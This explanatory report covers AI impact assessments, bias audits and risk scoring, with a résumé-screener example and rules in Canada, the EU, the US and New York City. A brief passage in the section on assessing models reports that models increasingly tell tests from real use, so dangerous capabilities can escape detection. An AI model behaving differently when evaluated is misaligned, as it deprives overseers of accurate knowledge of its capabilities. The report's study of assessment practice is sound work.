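# AI risk and impact assessments: what they contain and whether they find bias and security risks

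## What an AI impact assessment is and what would count as its working

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI system could affect people, with a plan for preventing or reducing the harms. An organization normally does one before putting the system into use and updates it later. Governments and companies require these assessments mainly for systems that affect jobs, benefits, credit, health care or policing. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, has covered them since May 2025. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes it as guidance for organizations assessing how a system and its foreseeable uses might affect individuals, groups and society.

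### One hiring tool, three documents

An employer that gets thousands of applications a year might want a résumé screener, which is software that reads each CV, scores it and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. The company that builds the software is the developer, and the employer, which uses it on applicants, is the deployer. Examining the screener could produce an impact assessment, a risk assessment or a bias audit. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a guide for employers who buy such tools, defines each separately.

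The employer's staff would start the impact assessment before choosing a product. They would write down what problem they want the screener to solve, whether AI suits it, who applies for these jobs, which of them could lose out, and how a rejected applicant could get a human to review the decision. They would also talk to likely applicants. The UK government advises doing this twice, first for the kind of system the employer wants and again, before launch, for the one it bought. The result is a broad document, mostly prose, and its conclusion could be that the employer should not buy a screener at all.

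A risk assessment is narrower and often forms one part of the impact assessment. It lists particular harms, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and gives a mitigation for each (a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe). One entry for the screener would probably cover gaps in employment. According to the guide, a sifting tool may treat such gaps in a way that most disadvantages parents, carers and people with disabilities or long-term illnesses. The employer might respond by removing dates from CVs before scoring. Someone would then have to accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation.

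A bias audit can compare selection rates, the percentage of each group that passes. If 600 men and 400 women apply and the screener passes 180 men and 84 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.70. A US rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In an invented case in the guide, a supplier's audit of a CV-scoring system shows that disabled and neurodivergent applicants may be disadvantaged. The buyer goes ahead but sends anyone who declares a disability to manual review, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months.

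In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues draw on their own practice to make a similar distinction between a broad ethical risk assessment and a narrower technical bias assessment, and explain how the two depend on each other. In the case of the screener, an auditor who has data on sex and ethnicity will not compare carers with everyone else unless someone has already listed carers as people who could lose out.

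People in the field do not keep to these definitions. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit" and notes that laws may use the word to mean a self-assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the Canadian government's own impact assessment as a "mandatory risk assessment tool". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) reports no standard process or common vocabulary, although most methods involve identifying and ranking risks, planning mitigations, monitoring and communicating the results.

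An impact assessment studies the consequences of an AI system, while an audit checks the system, or claims about it, against something stated in advance, such as a ratio or a legal rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the two as separate instruments, and traces the first regulated market for audits to New York City's hiring law, in force since July 2023.

### Where the practice came from

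Impact assessments were in use long before they were applied to AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an Environmental Impact Statement on how a proposed action would affect the human environment. Privacy assessments were built on the same idea, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation made data protection impact assessments compulsory for some uses of personal data.

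In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied the model to automated decisions by public agencies. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group, they worried that agencies were acquiring systems nobody outside knew about. The data analysis company Palantir, for example, had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Under their proposal, an agency would assess its own systems, give outside researchers a way to review them, disclose them to the public before acquiring them, and take public comments. Governments would also give people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. They pointed out that data protection assessments stay out of public view and have no built-in review by outside researchers. They also acknowledged that environmental statements had made agencies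 more sensitive to environmental values without solving environmental degradation.

Canada turned the idea into a rule for its federal government. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) took effect on April 1, 2019, and gave departments a year to comply. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before a system goes into production, update it when the system's functions or scope change, and publish the final results. A scored questionnaire places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards required. Canada kept AI Now's self-assessment and publication, added expert review for all but the lowest level, and left out the public comment period before acquisition. A person can contest a decision the system helped make, but the directive has no procedure for contesting the assessment.

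### Harms, and the impacts that stand in for them

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that an assessment measures "impacts", which institutions have agreed to count as stand-ins for the harms people suffer. Its clearest example is environmental. Assessors estimate the level of pollutants in a water supply with and without a project, and the difference is the impact. They do not measure the harms themselves, such as disease, inedible crops and the lost enjoyment of a river.

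Institutions have good reason to work this way, since officials cannot compare or act on harms unless they are expressed in a common form. But the stand-in can diverge from the harm it represents. Metcalf and colleagues cite limits on lead exposure that risk assessments helped to set and that later turned out to permit damage to children's thinking and behaviour.

The screener has the same weakness. Its impact ratio was 0.70. If the developer adjusts the software to pass 156 men instead of 180, the men's selection rate drops to 26% and the ratio rises to 0.81, above the US threshold. The change rejects 24 more men and helps no women, since the same 84 pass as before.

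In 2018, Facebook hired consultants to assess its role in Myanmar and the effects on human rights. Critics had accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants listed, as an impact on the right to security, that accounts spreading hate speech or inciting violence might go unidentified and stay up. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment did not mention the refugee crisis.

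Their remedy is to define impacts so that they match harms as closely as possible, with help from the people affected, and to put the results before a "forum", meaning a body that can demand changes. A company that judges its own assessment acts as its own forum, and over time may come to define what compliance means. None of this gives assessors a ready way to measure impacts. The research institute Data & Society set up its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* in May 2023 to develop methods, and the lab still lists what an impact is and how to measure one among its questions.

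### Assessing a use and assessing a model

Developers of the largest general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields, also publish documents about risk, but these cover a whole model rather than one system in one use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. These risks include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The 2026 edition of the safety report leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered.

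A résumé screener may well run on one of these models. The employer would learn little from the developer's report about who gets an interview, because that depends on the employer's instructions, the job criteria, the cut-off score and the people who apply. The employer, in turn, cannot test a model for weapons knowledge. One difficulty applies to both the developer's and the employer's tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

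### Three tests

In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) saw a lack of empirical evidence on whether algorithmic impact assessments would become effective, or even desirable. Looking for that evidence requires defining "effective", which can mean three fairly separate things: that assessments detect real risks, that different assessors agree, and that assessments change decisions.

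It is hard to tell whether an assessment detects harms, for logical as well as practical reasons. We judge it by whether it found the system's harms, but we know about those harms only from the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress and propose to resolve it through consensus among experts, affected communities and a legitimate forum. Consensus can settle what should count as a harm, but people who agree on that may still overlook a flaw.

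Measuring detection therefore requires cases where the flaws are known independently of the assessment. A researcher could alter a screener to deduct points for career breaks, give it to assessors without telling them, and count how many find the flaw. Planted flaws allow an exact count but may be easier to find than natural ones. The researcher could instead compare old assessments with real harms that came to light afterwards, though the record of these is patchy because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. With either method, the researcher has to count false alarms as well as missed risks. Otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by listing every conceivable harm, which would help nobody.

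**Agreement.** If two competent assessors reach different results on the same screener, the employer's result depends partly on which assessor it hired. Measuring agreement requires independent assessments of the same system and a correction for chance. Two people who each call 90% of systems "low risk" at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

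Agreement between assessors varies a great deal with the task in existing results. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. Their scores matched exactly in 60% of instances and were within one level in 96.7%. Kappa, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.58. The assessors tended to differ where a document described a safeguard but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a protocol for payments by AI agents, found higher agreement. Eight raters' scores produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The raters had practised on two examples and filled in only the component scores, from which the researchers derived the band.

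Raters agree less when a question calls for a value judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between responses. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and the disagreement was systematic because they held different views of what an AI should do in those cases. An impact assessment contains some questions that call for value judgments and some that don't, so a single agreement figure for the whole assessment would hide this difference.

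The assessor's technical choices also affect the results. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same threshold flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration, though the researchers caution that the way they extracted scores limits this result. Even high agreement between assessors would not show that their findings are correct, because they could share the same blind spot.

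An assessment can be accurate and repeatable without changing any of the organization's decisions. To show that it changed one, a researcher needs to know what the organization would have done without it, either from dated plans made before and after the assessment or from similar systems that nobody assessed. Facebook removed accounts belonging to Myanmar's military, but it was responding to public pressure as well as the assessment, and no one can tell how much the assessment contributed.

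A study of facial analysis software comes closer. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, had found that commercial products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the products again. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, reports that every audited company had released a new version with smaller disparities. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products that the first audit had not covered, and Metcalf and colleagues report that these were significantly more biased. This comparison group makes the study much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone. However, the audit was public and named the companies, unlike most impact assessments.

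### Why a completed form or a clean result is not enough

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees the directive, has published an assessment of its own pilot of Knockri, a hiring tool that scores candidates' recorded interviews. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rates the pilot at Level I, the lowest level, for which the directive requires no peer review. On bias, the assessment relies on the vendor's research, which found that the tool measured candidates equally well across demographic groups. The secretariat had not yet done its own study of group differences, which it planned to do "when technically feasible".

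The form contains no independent check that could have caught a bias the vendor missed. It records only one team's answers, so we can't tell whether another team would have given the same ones. The secretariat had already selected the vendor and listed the project's phase as "implementation". The pilot did have real protections, since staff would review every candidate regardless of score and candidates could ask for an in-person assessment. The form does not show whether the impact assessment prompted these protections or the team had already planned them.

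The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK point out that a system that passes an audit for gender bias may still discriminate in other ways. Even for gender, the value of a pass depends on how reliably the audit detects bias. If 30 of 100 screeners are biased, an auditor who catches half of the biased ones and never flags a fair one will issue 85 clean reports, 15 of them wrong. An auditor who never finds bias will issue 100 clean reports, 30 of them wrong. An employer with a single clean report can't tell from the report which kind of auditor issued it.

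## Deciding whether a system must be assessed

Before writing an assessment, an organization has to work out whether a rule requires one, who must do it and by what date. The answer often depends less on the software than on who uses it, where the affected people are and how much weight the user gives its output. Several start dates have moved, and guides written in 2024 or 2025 still give the old ones. The table lists seven rules and their status in December 2026.

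| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act, and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal department uses a system to make or support a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests | The department, before the system goes into production | In force, with amendments of June 24, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | A public body or private provider of public services uses a high-risk system, or anyone uses AI to score credit or price life and health insurance | The deployer, before first use | Does not apply until December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
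| GDPR, Article 35 | A use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people | The organization that decides why and how to use the data, beforehand | In force since May 2018 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The agency, before deployment | Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the required practices |
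| California's privacy regulations | A covered business lets technology replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in a significant decision | The business, before use, or by the end of 2027 for uses that began before 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | A system is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as hiring | The deployer, every year and after substantial changes | Start moved in 2025 from February 1 to June 30, 2026; check the current statute for later changes |
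| New York City's Local Law 144 | An employer uses a tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion in hiring or promotion | The employer, which needs a bias audit less than a year old | The city has enforced it since July 5, 2023 |

### Rules for public bodies

Canada's directive binds about 97 federal institutions and no private companies, but it applies broadly within government. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any technology, including simple hand-written rules, that assists or replaces an official's judgment in a decision about a person or business. A system is covered even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary. One of the guide's examples is a résumé screener that filters candidates for interview. Software that applies a legal age limit of 18 is not covered, because applying the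 limit takes no judgment. Laboratory tests on sample data are not covered either, but a pilot is covered once its results affect real people.

Exemptions include the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems. A system that a department acquired before April 1, 2020 is also exempt until the department changes it significantly, for example by using it on a new group of clients. A security patch does not count as a significant change.

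Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is responsible for the assessment, unless the head of the department names someone else. The June 2025 amendments strengthened the accountability of senior officials and the requirements for testing and monitoring. They also added more detailed questions to the assessment, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

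The White House Office of Management and Budget set a comparable rule for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. An agency must do an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. This test is narrower than Canada's because it may exclude AI whose output only informs an official. The agency's own officials decide whether a system is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

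The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, including hiring, credit and access to public benefits. Only some organizations that use such systems must assess the effect on people's rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organizations that use AI to score people for credit or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers. Organizations that are covered must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use and send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.

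The European Union's assessment requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original date. According to the regulation, the start was delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

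For products already on sale, the delay could last much longer. A high-risk system that reaches the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from most of the Act until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the product model, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling the same unchanged product to new customers in 2029. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

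### Rules that reach private employers

The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. One example in Article 35 is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. For a résumé screener, the employer normally has to do the assessment. An organization that must also do an assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act can reuse parts of this one. European data law may also change, since a companion proposal, the Data Omnibus, was still under negotiation when the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law published *AI Omnibus*, its analysis of the 2026 changes.

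California regulators have made clear that existing anti-discrimination law applies fully to automated hiring, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). That makes an employer liable for discriminatory results, but the requirement to conduct a risk assessment comes from the state's privacy regulations. In July 2026, legislators were also working on bills that would add testing and transparency duties for employers and developers.

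Colorado's 2024 law went further, requiring deployers to assess any system that played a substantial part in a consequential decision. Legislators postponed the law to June 2026 before it took effect, and pressure to rewrite it continued, so the original text and that date may no longer apply.

New York City's law requires only a bias audit and a notice to applicants. The official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the duties:

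- An independent auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either.
- The employer publishes a summary of the results, including the number of applicants in each group.
- The employer gives candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

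The employer is responsible for the audit, even if the vendor arranges it. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and to fully remote jobs associated with one. It does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" as relying on the tool's score or ranking alone, weighting it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. A tool that an employer uses in none of these ways needs no audit.

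### One screener under seven rules

Suppose a private company with offices in Manhattan and Dublin buys a résumé screener from a vendor, and its recruiters see only the highest-scoring applicants.

The Canadian directive and the US memorandum do not apply because the company is not a government body. The company needs a bias audit for its Manhattan vacancies because the screener rejects people on its score alone. For its Dublin vacancies, it needs a data protection impact assessment before the screener processes any CVs. The screener will count as high-risk under the AI Act from December 2027, unless the product was on the market earlier and has not changed significantly. Even if the screener is high-risk, the company will need a fundamental rights impact assessment only if it provides public services. If people in California or Colorado apply, the company also has to check those states'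 rules.

The same software needs a different document for Dublin than for Manhattan. For applicants who live in New York, none of the seven rules requires the company to ask the wider questions of an impact assessment, such as whether the screener treats carers unfairly.

### How systems stay outside the rules

The company could avoid the New York audit and still use the screener. It might stop rejecting people on the screener's score alone and combine three marks out of 100, from the screener, a recruiter and a skills test. If these are weighted 40%, 30% and 30%, the law applies because the screener's score has the largest weight. Changing the weights to 33%, 34% and 33% gives the recruiter's mark slightly more weight, so the law no longer applies, provided the company doesn't use the screener's score to overrule the other marks.

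The change may make little difference to applicants. An applicant with 90 from the screener and 65 from both the recruiter and the test beats one with 50 from the screener and 80 from both the others, by 75 to 68 under the old weights and by about 73 to 70 under the new ones. The applicant with the higher screener score wins either way, even though the recruiter and the test both favor the other, but the screener has to be audited only under the old weights.

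A system can also escape assessment because of how a law defines the technology. New York's definition covers techniques that identify which inputs matter and how much. A screening tool that uses points set by hand, such as ten for a degree and minus five for a career break, probably falls outside that definition, although it could disadvantage carers just as reliably. Canada's directive would cover the same tool if a federal department used it. The New York law also excludes software that searches a bank of résumés and picks people to invite to apply, because the people it passes over have not applied for the job.

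A recruiter's approval of the screener's shortlist formally makes the decision a human one, but in Canada this does not affect whether the directive applies. The EU seems to be moving the same way. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even when a person makes the final one. For human involvement to count under California's privacy regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. New York's test depends on how the employer uses and weights the score, something applicants cannot see.

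In most of these regimes, the organization that would bear the cost of an assessment is also the first to decide whether it needs one. The regimes differ in how much of a record that decision leaves. Under the AI Act, a vendor may exempt a system on the high-risk list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A screener that profiles applicants cannot be exempted this way. A vendor that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, show the document to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the entry summarizing the vendor's grounds, so the public will be able to see which exemption the vendor claimed but not why it thought the exemption applied.

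Canadian departments also decide for themselves whether they are in scope, but they need a central board's approval for an exception to a requirement. Outsiders can partly check these decisions against the government's published register of its AI systems. The register drew on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as published assessments, so it may include some systems without an assessment. A New York employer that decides it is out of scope does not have to file or publish anything.

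### The search for New York's audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the New York law. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers chose these employers at random from a list of 511, made up mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates.

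The students searched as a determined job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but they did not submit applications. They recorded anything that might be relevant, and the researchers then removed irrelevant documents, such as privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers also asked employers whether the search had missed anything and found two more audits this way.

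| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The data do not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are violations.

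Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the law applied. Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 14 had published audits. The publication rate was 5% if all 267 used covered tools, 28% if 50 did, and 100% if only those 14 did. These rates assume that all 14 needed an audit, although some may have published one as a precaution.

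The employers' replies suggest that many published no audit because they had decided for themselves that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said it did not. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

Employers also had reasons not to disclose their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the researchers knew of none. An applicant who doesn't know that an employer uses a tool can hardly complain about it. A published audit showing a low impact ratio could also become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the fine. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8, and some auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients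 had paid for audits and then declined to post them. These findings are consistent with employers publishing selectively, but don't prove that they did.

These figures are from 2023 and mostly cover professional jobs, and the search missed any notices that employers sent only after someone applied. The state comptroller has since reviewed the city's enforcement. But the number of employers the law covers will remain unknown as long as employers can place themselves outside its scope without telling anyone.

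### How wide should the trigger be?

Wright and colleagues propose that a system's purpose should determine whether the law covers it. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how the employer said it used the result. This would cover both the screener with the 33% weight and the one with hand-set points. Employers would also publish their audits in one place, in a common format.

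The obvious objection is cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the EU AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The estimate covers compliance with the Act's high-risk rules, so it is little guide to the cost of an impact assessment alone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

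A broad rule for which systems must be assessed can also lead reviewers to read fewer of the serious cases. Imagine an authority that can read 100 assessments a year and chooses them at random. If a narrow rule produces 200 assessments, 60 of them for systems with serious problems, the authority would read about 30 of the serious ones. If a broad rule produces 2,000 assessments, 150 of them serious, it would read seven or eight. The broad rule does better only if the authority can pick out the serious cases, or if organizations fix problems themselves while writing the assessments.

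The main argument for a broad trigger is that an organization has to apply it before it knows how risky the system is. If a rule covers only dangerous systems, the organization has to guess what the assessment would find, and it has a financial reason to underestimate the risk. The number of people affected also matters. PYMNTS describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers, which found that one vendor's recommendations disproportionately disadvantaged Black and Asian applicants. Under New York's approach, 150 employers could use the same product and reach different conclusions about whether it needs an audit.

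Civil society groups make a related case about Europe. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights organizations, says the changes weaken the AI Act before its safeguards apply and "should never have been put forward". ECNL is more positive about one part of the outcome, because the fundamental rights assessment was kept, although some companies proposed abolishing it. During the negotiations, data protection assessments could in effect have replaced it, and ECNL objects that those are not published and in practice do not cover the full range of rights.

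Canada's approach answers much of the cost objection. Nearly any system that contributes to a federal decision about someone must go through the questionnaire, but the heavier duties, such as outside review, start only at higher impact levels. Most arguments for a narrow trigger are arguments against applying every requirement to every system, and a short first assessment avoids that. In New York, a trigger based on purpose would still have a drawback. Employers there now have a reason to rely less on automated scores, because doing so takes them out of the law's scope, and those who keep the tool would lose that reason.

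## Filling in the questionnaire and scoring the risk

Many assessment templates require written answers but produce no score. Canada's tool is a scored questionnaire. It is the easiest to examine because the government publishes the scoring rules and departments publish their completed forms.

### From answers to a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

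| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients, the risk that someone exploits the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who built it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether staff can explain its outputs, how it uses protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
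| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether anyone can reverse them |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, measures against bias |
| Mitigation: consultation | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| Mitigation: other measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy |

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score. A score of up to 25% of the 169 points puts a system at Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% at Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% at Level III (high), and 76% to 100% at Level IV (very high).

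A raw score of 88 is 52% of 169, which puts a system at Level III. The tool deducts 15% from the raw score if the department has at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, which is 61.6, so the department needs 62. The deduction lowers the score from 88 to 74.8, or 44%, and moves the system to Level II. A department with 61 points gets no deduction, so its system stays at Level III.

The deduction is all or nothing. Raising the mitigation score from 0 to 61, or from 62 to 77, doesn't change the risk score, but in this example the 62nd point lowers it by 13.2 points. The same deduction would move any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 down from Level III to Level II.

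Missing information can also lower a system's level. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the department with 88 points didn't know the answers to questions worth six of those points, it would score 82, or 48.5%. The system would then be at Level II without any deduction for mitigation, and the department would face lighter requirements because it knew less about its own system. The secretariat asks departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before production, and the second round should fill many of the gaps. Some may remain if a vendor won't share the information.

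Adding up points also lets mild answers in one area offset severe ones in another. A system with the maximum for impact and decision and no other points would score 60, which is 36% and Level II. One with no points for impact or decision and the maximum everywhere else would score 109, which is 64% and Level III. No real system would score like either of these, but they show that the worst possible effects on people can't put a system in the upper two levels by themselves.

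The weights behind these totals are judgments. Kaye reports in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the secretariat's team sets a question's points by considering how significant the question is relative to the others.

### What each level requires

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive sets these requirements, among others. The June 2025 amendments may have changed some details, but the type of outside review and how much humans are involved still depend on the level.

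| Level | Outside review | Notice to the public | Who makes the decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
| II | At least one expert | A plain-language notice | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None |
| III | At least two experts | A notice and a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | The head of the department |
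| IV | At least two experts | A notice and a published description of the system | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

So once the system with 88 points earns its 62nd mitigation point, it is no longer required to have the second expert, the department head's sign-off, or a person to make the final decision.

The measures in this table do not lower the level that required them. A Level III system stays at Level III after the department hires two reviewers for it. The mitigation score comes from the department's answers to other questions, such as whom it consulted, whether it has a process for testing data for bias, what its audit trail records and how people can appeal.

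The directive already requires some of these for systems at every level, including testing for bias and offering applicable ways of challenging a decision. In the version of the form that the secretariat used for its Knockri pilot, a documented process for testing data for bias earned two points and an appeals process earned two more, so part of the deduction rewards departments for doing what the directive requires.

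### Published forms close to a boundary

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own form for Knockri, the hiring tool that scores recorded interviews, shows how much can depend on one answer. The pilot had a raw score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37. The form's results fit the maximums in an earlier version of the Secretariat's assessment tool, which were 126 and 46. With those maximums, the raw score was 26.2%, just inside Level II. The mitigation score was the lowest that earned the deduction, which reduced the final score to 28, or 22%, and put the pilot at Level I. With one mitigation point less, the pilot would have stayed at Level II.

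One of those 37 points was for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment. The team answered yes, but wrote about the assessment in the future tense and gave an estimated completion date. "Undertaken" can mean started, so the answer is defensible. If the team had answered no, it would have had 36 points and no deduction, and the pilot would have needed an outside reviewer and a public notice.

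The team's answer about personal information is harder to defend. They said the system did not use personal information as input, which scored zero, but later in the same form they wrote that Knockri would collect candidates' email addresses and voice recordings, and called this personal information. On another form of the same version, answering "yes" added four points, and using the information in a decision about the same person added two more. These six points would have put the pilot at Level II even with the deduction.

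The score also doesn't reflect whether the reasons for an answer make sense. The team rated the effect on candidates' economic interests as little to none, partly because the number of job openings stays the same however the employer selects people. That is true for candidates as a whole, but it leaves out the effect on someone who loses a job to another candidate.

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs employment insurance, assessed two similar models for sorting claims whose benefits might need recalculating. The same analyst completed both forms. The first model, for a one-time backlog, scored 27 on an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire and was rated Level II. The second, for continuing work, scored 30 on a newer version and was rated Level I. The second model probably got a lower level despite its higher score because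 the maximum score had gone up. Level II starts above 25% of the maximum, so 27 points reaches it only if the maximum is below 108.

The analyst also answered one question differently for the two models, though both were for the same insurance program. The question was whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The analyst answered yes for the first model, which added three points, and no for the second. If a yes was still worth three points, it would have raised the second model's score to 33 out of 126 and put it at Level II. The models were not identical, and there may have been a good reason for the change, but analysts are not asked on the form to explain it.

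Readers can learn little from either level about how well the models worked. According to the first form, about 10% of recalculations change someone's benefit, and the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change. If this means that nine out of ten claims it labels "no change" really have none, the department would be just as accurate if it gave every claim that label. The department estimated that a person wrongly passed over would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900.

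A deduction often doesn't change a system's level. A system at Public Services and Procurement Canada had a raw score of 54 and 37 mitigation points, so its score fell to 46, but it was at Level II either way. These forms show that a single debatable answer can decide whether anyone outside the department looks at a system, but there are too few of them to show how common such close cases are.

### What other templates ask

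*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl and colleagues, 2023) examined 38 assessment methods. They had enough in common for the review to describe a basic process, in which the organization describes the system and its purpose, works out whom it could affect and how, plans mitigations, and reviews the assessment later. But the methods did not fully agree on content, structure or how to carry out an assessment. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites the review as evidence that impact assessments lack a shared framework for evaluating, analyzing and reporting effects.

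Article 27 of the EU AI Act lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies who is likely to be affected and the specific risks to them. It also describes human oversight and what it will do if a risk materializes, including how people can complain. The Act gives no formula for scoring the answers.

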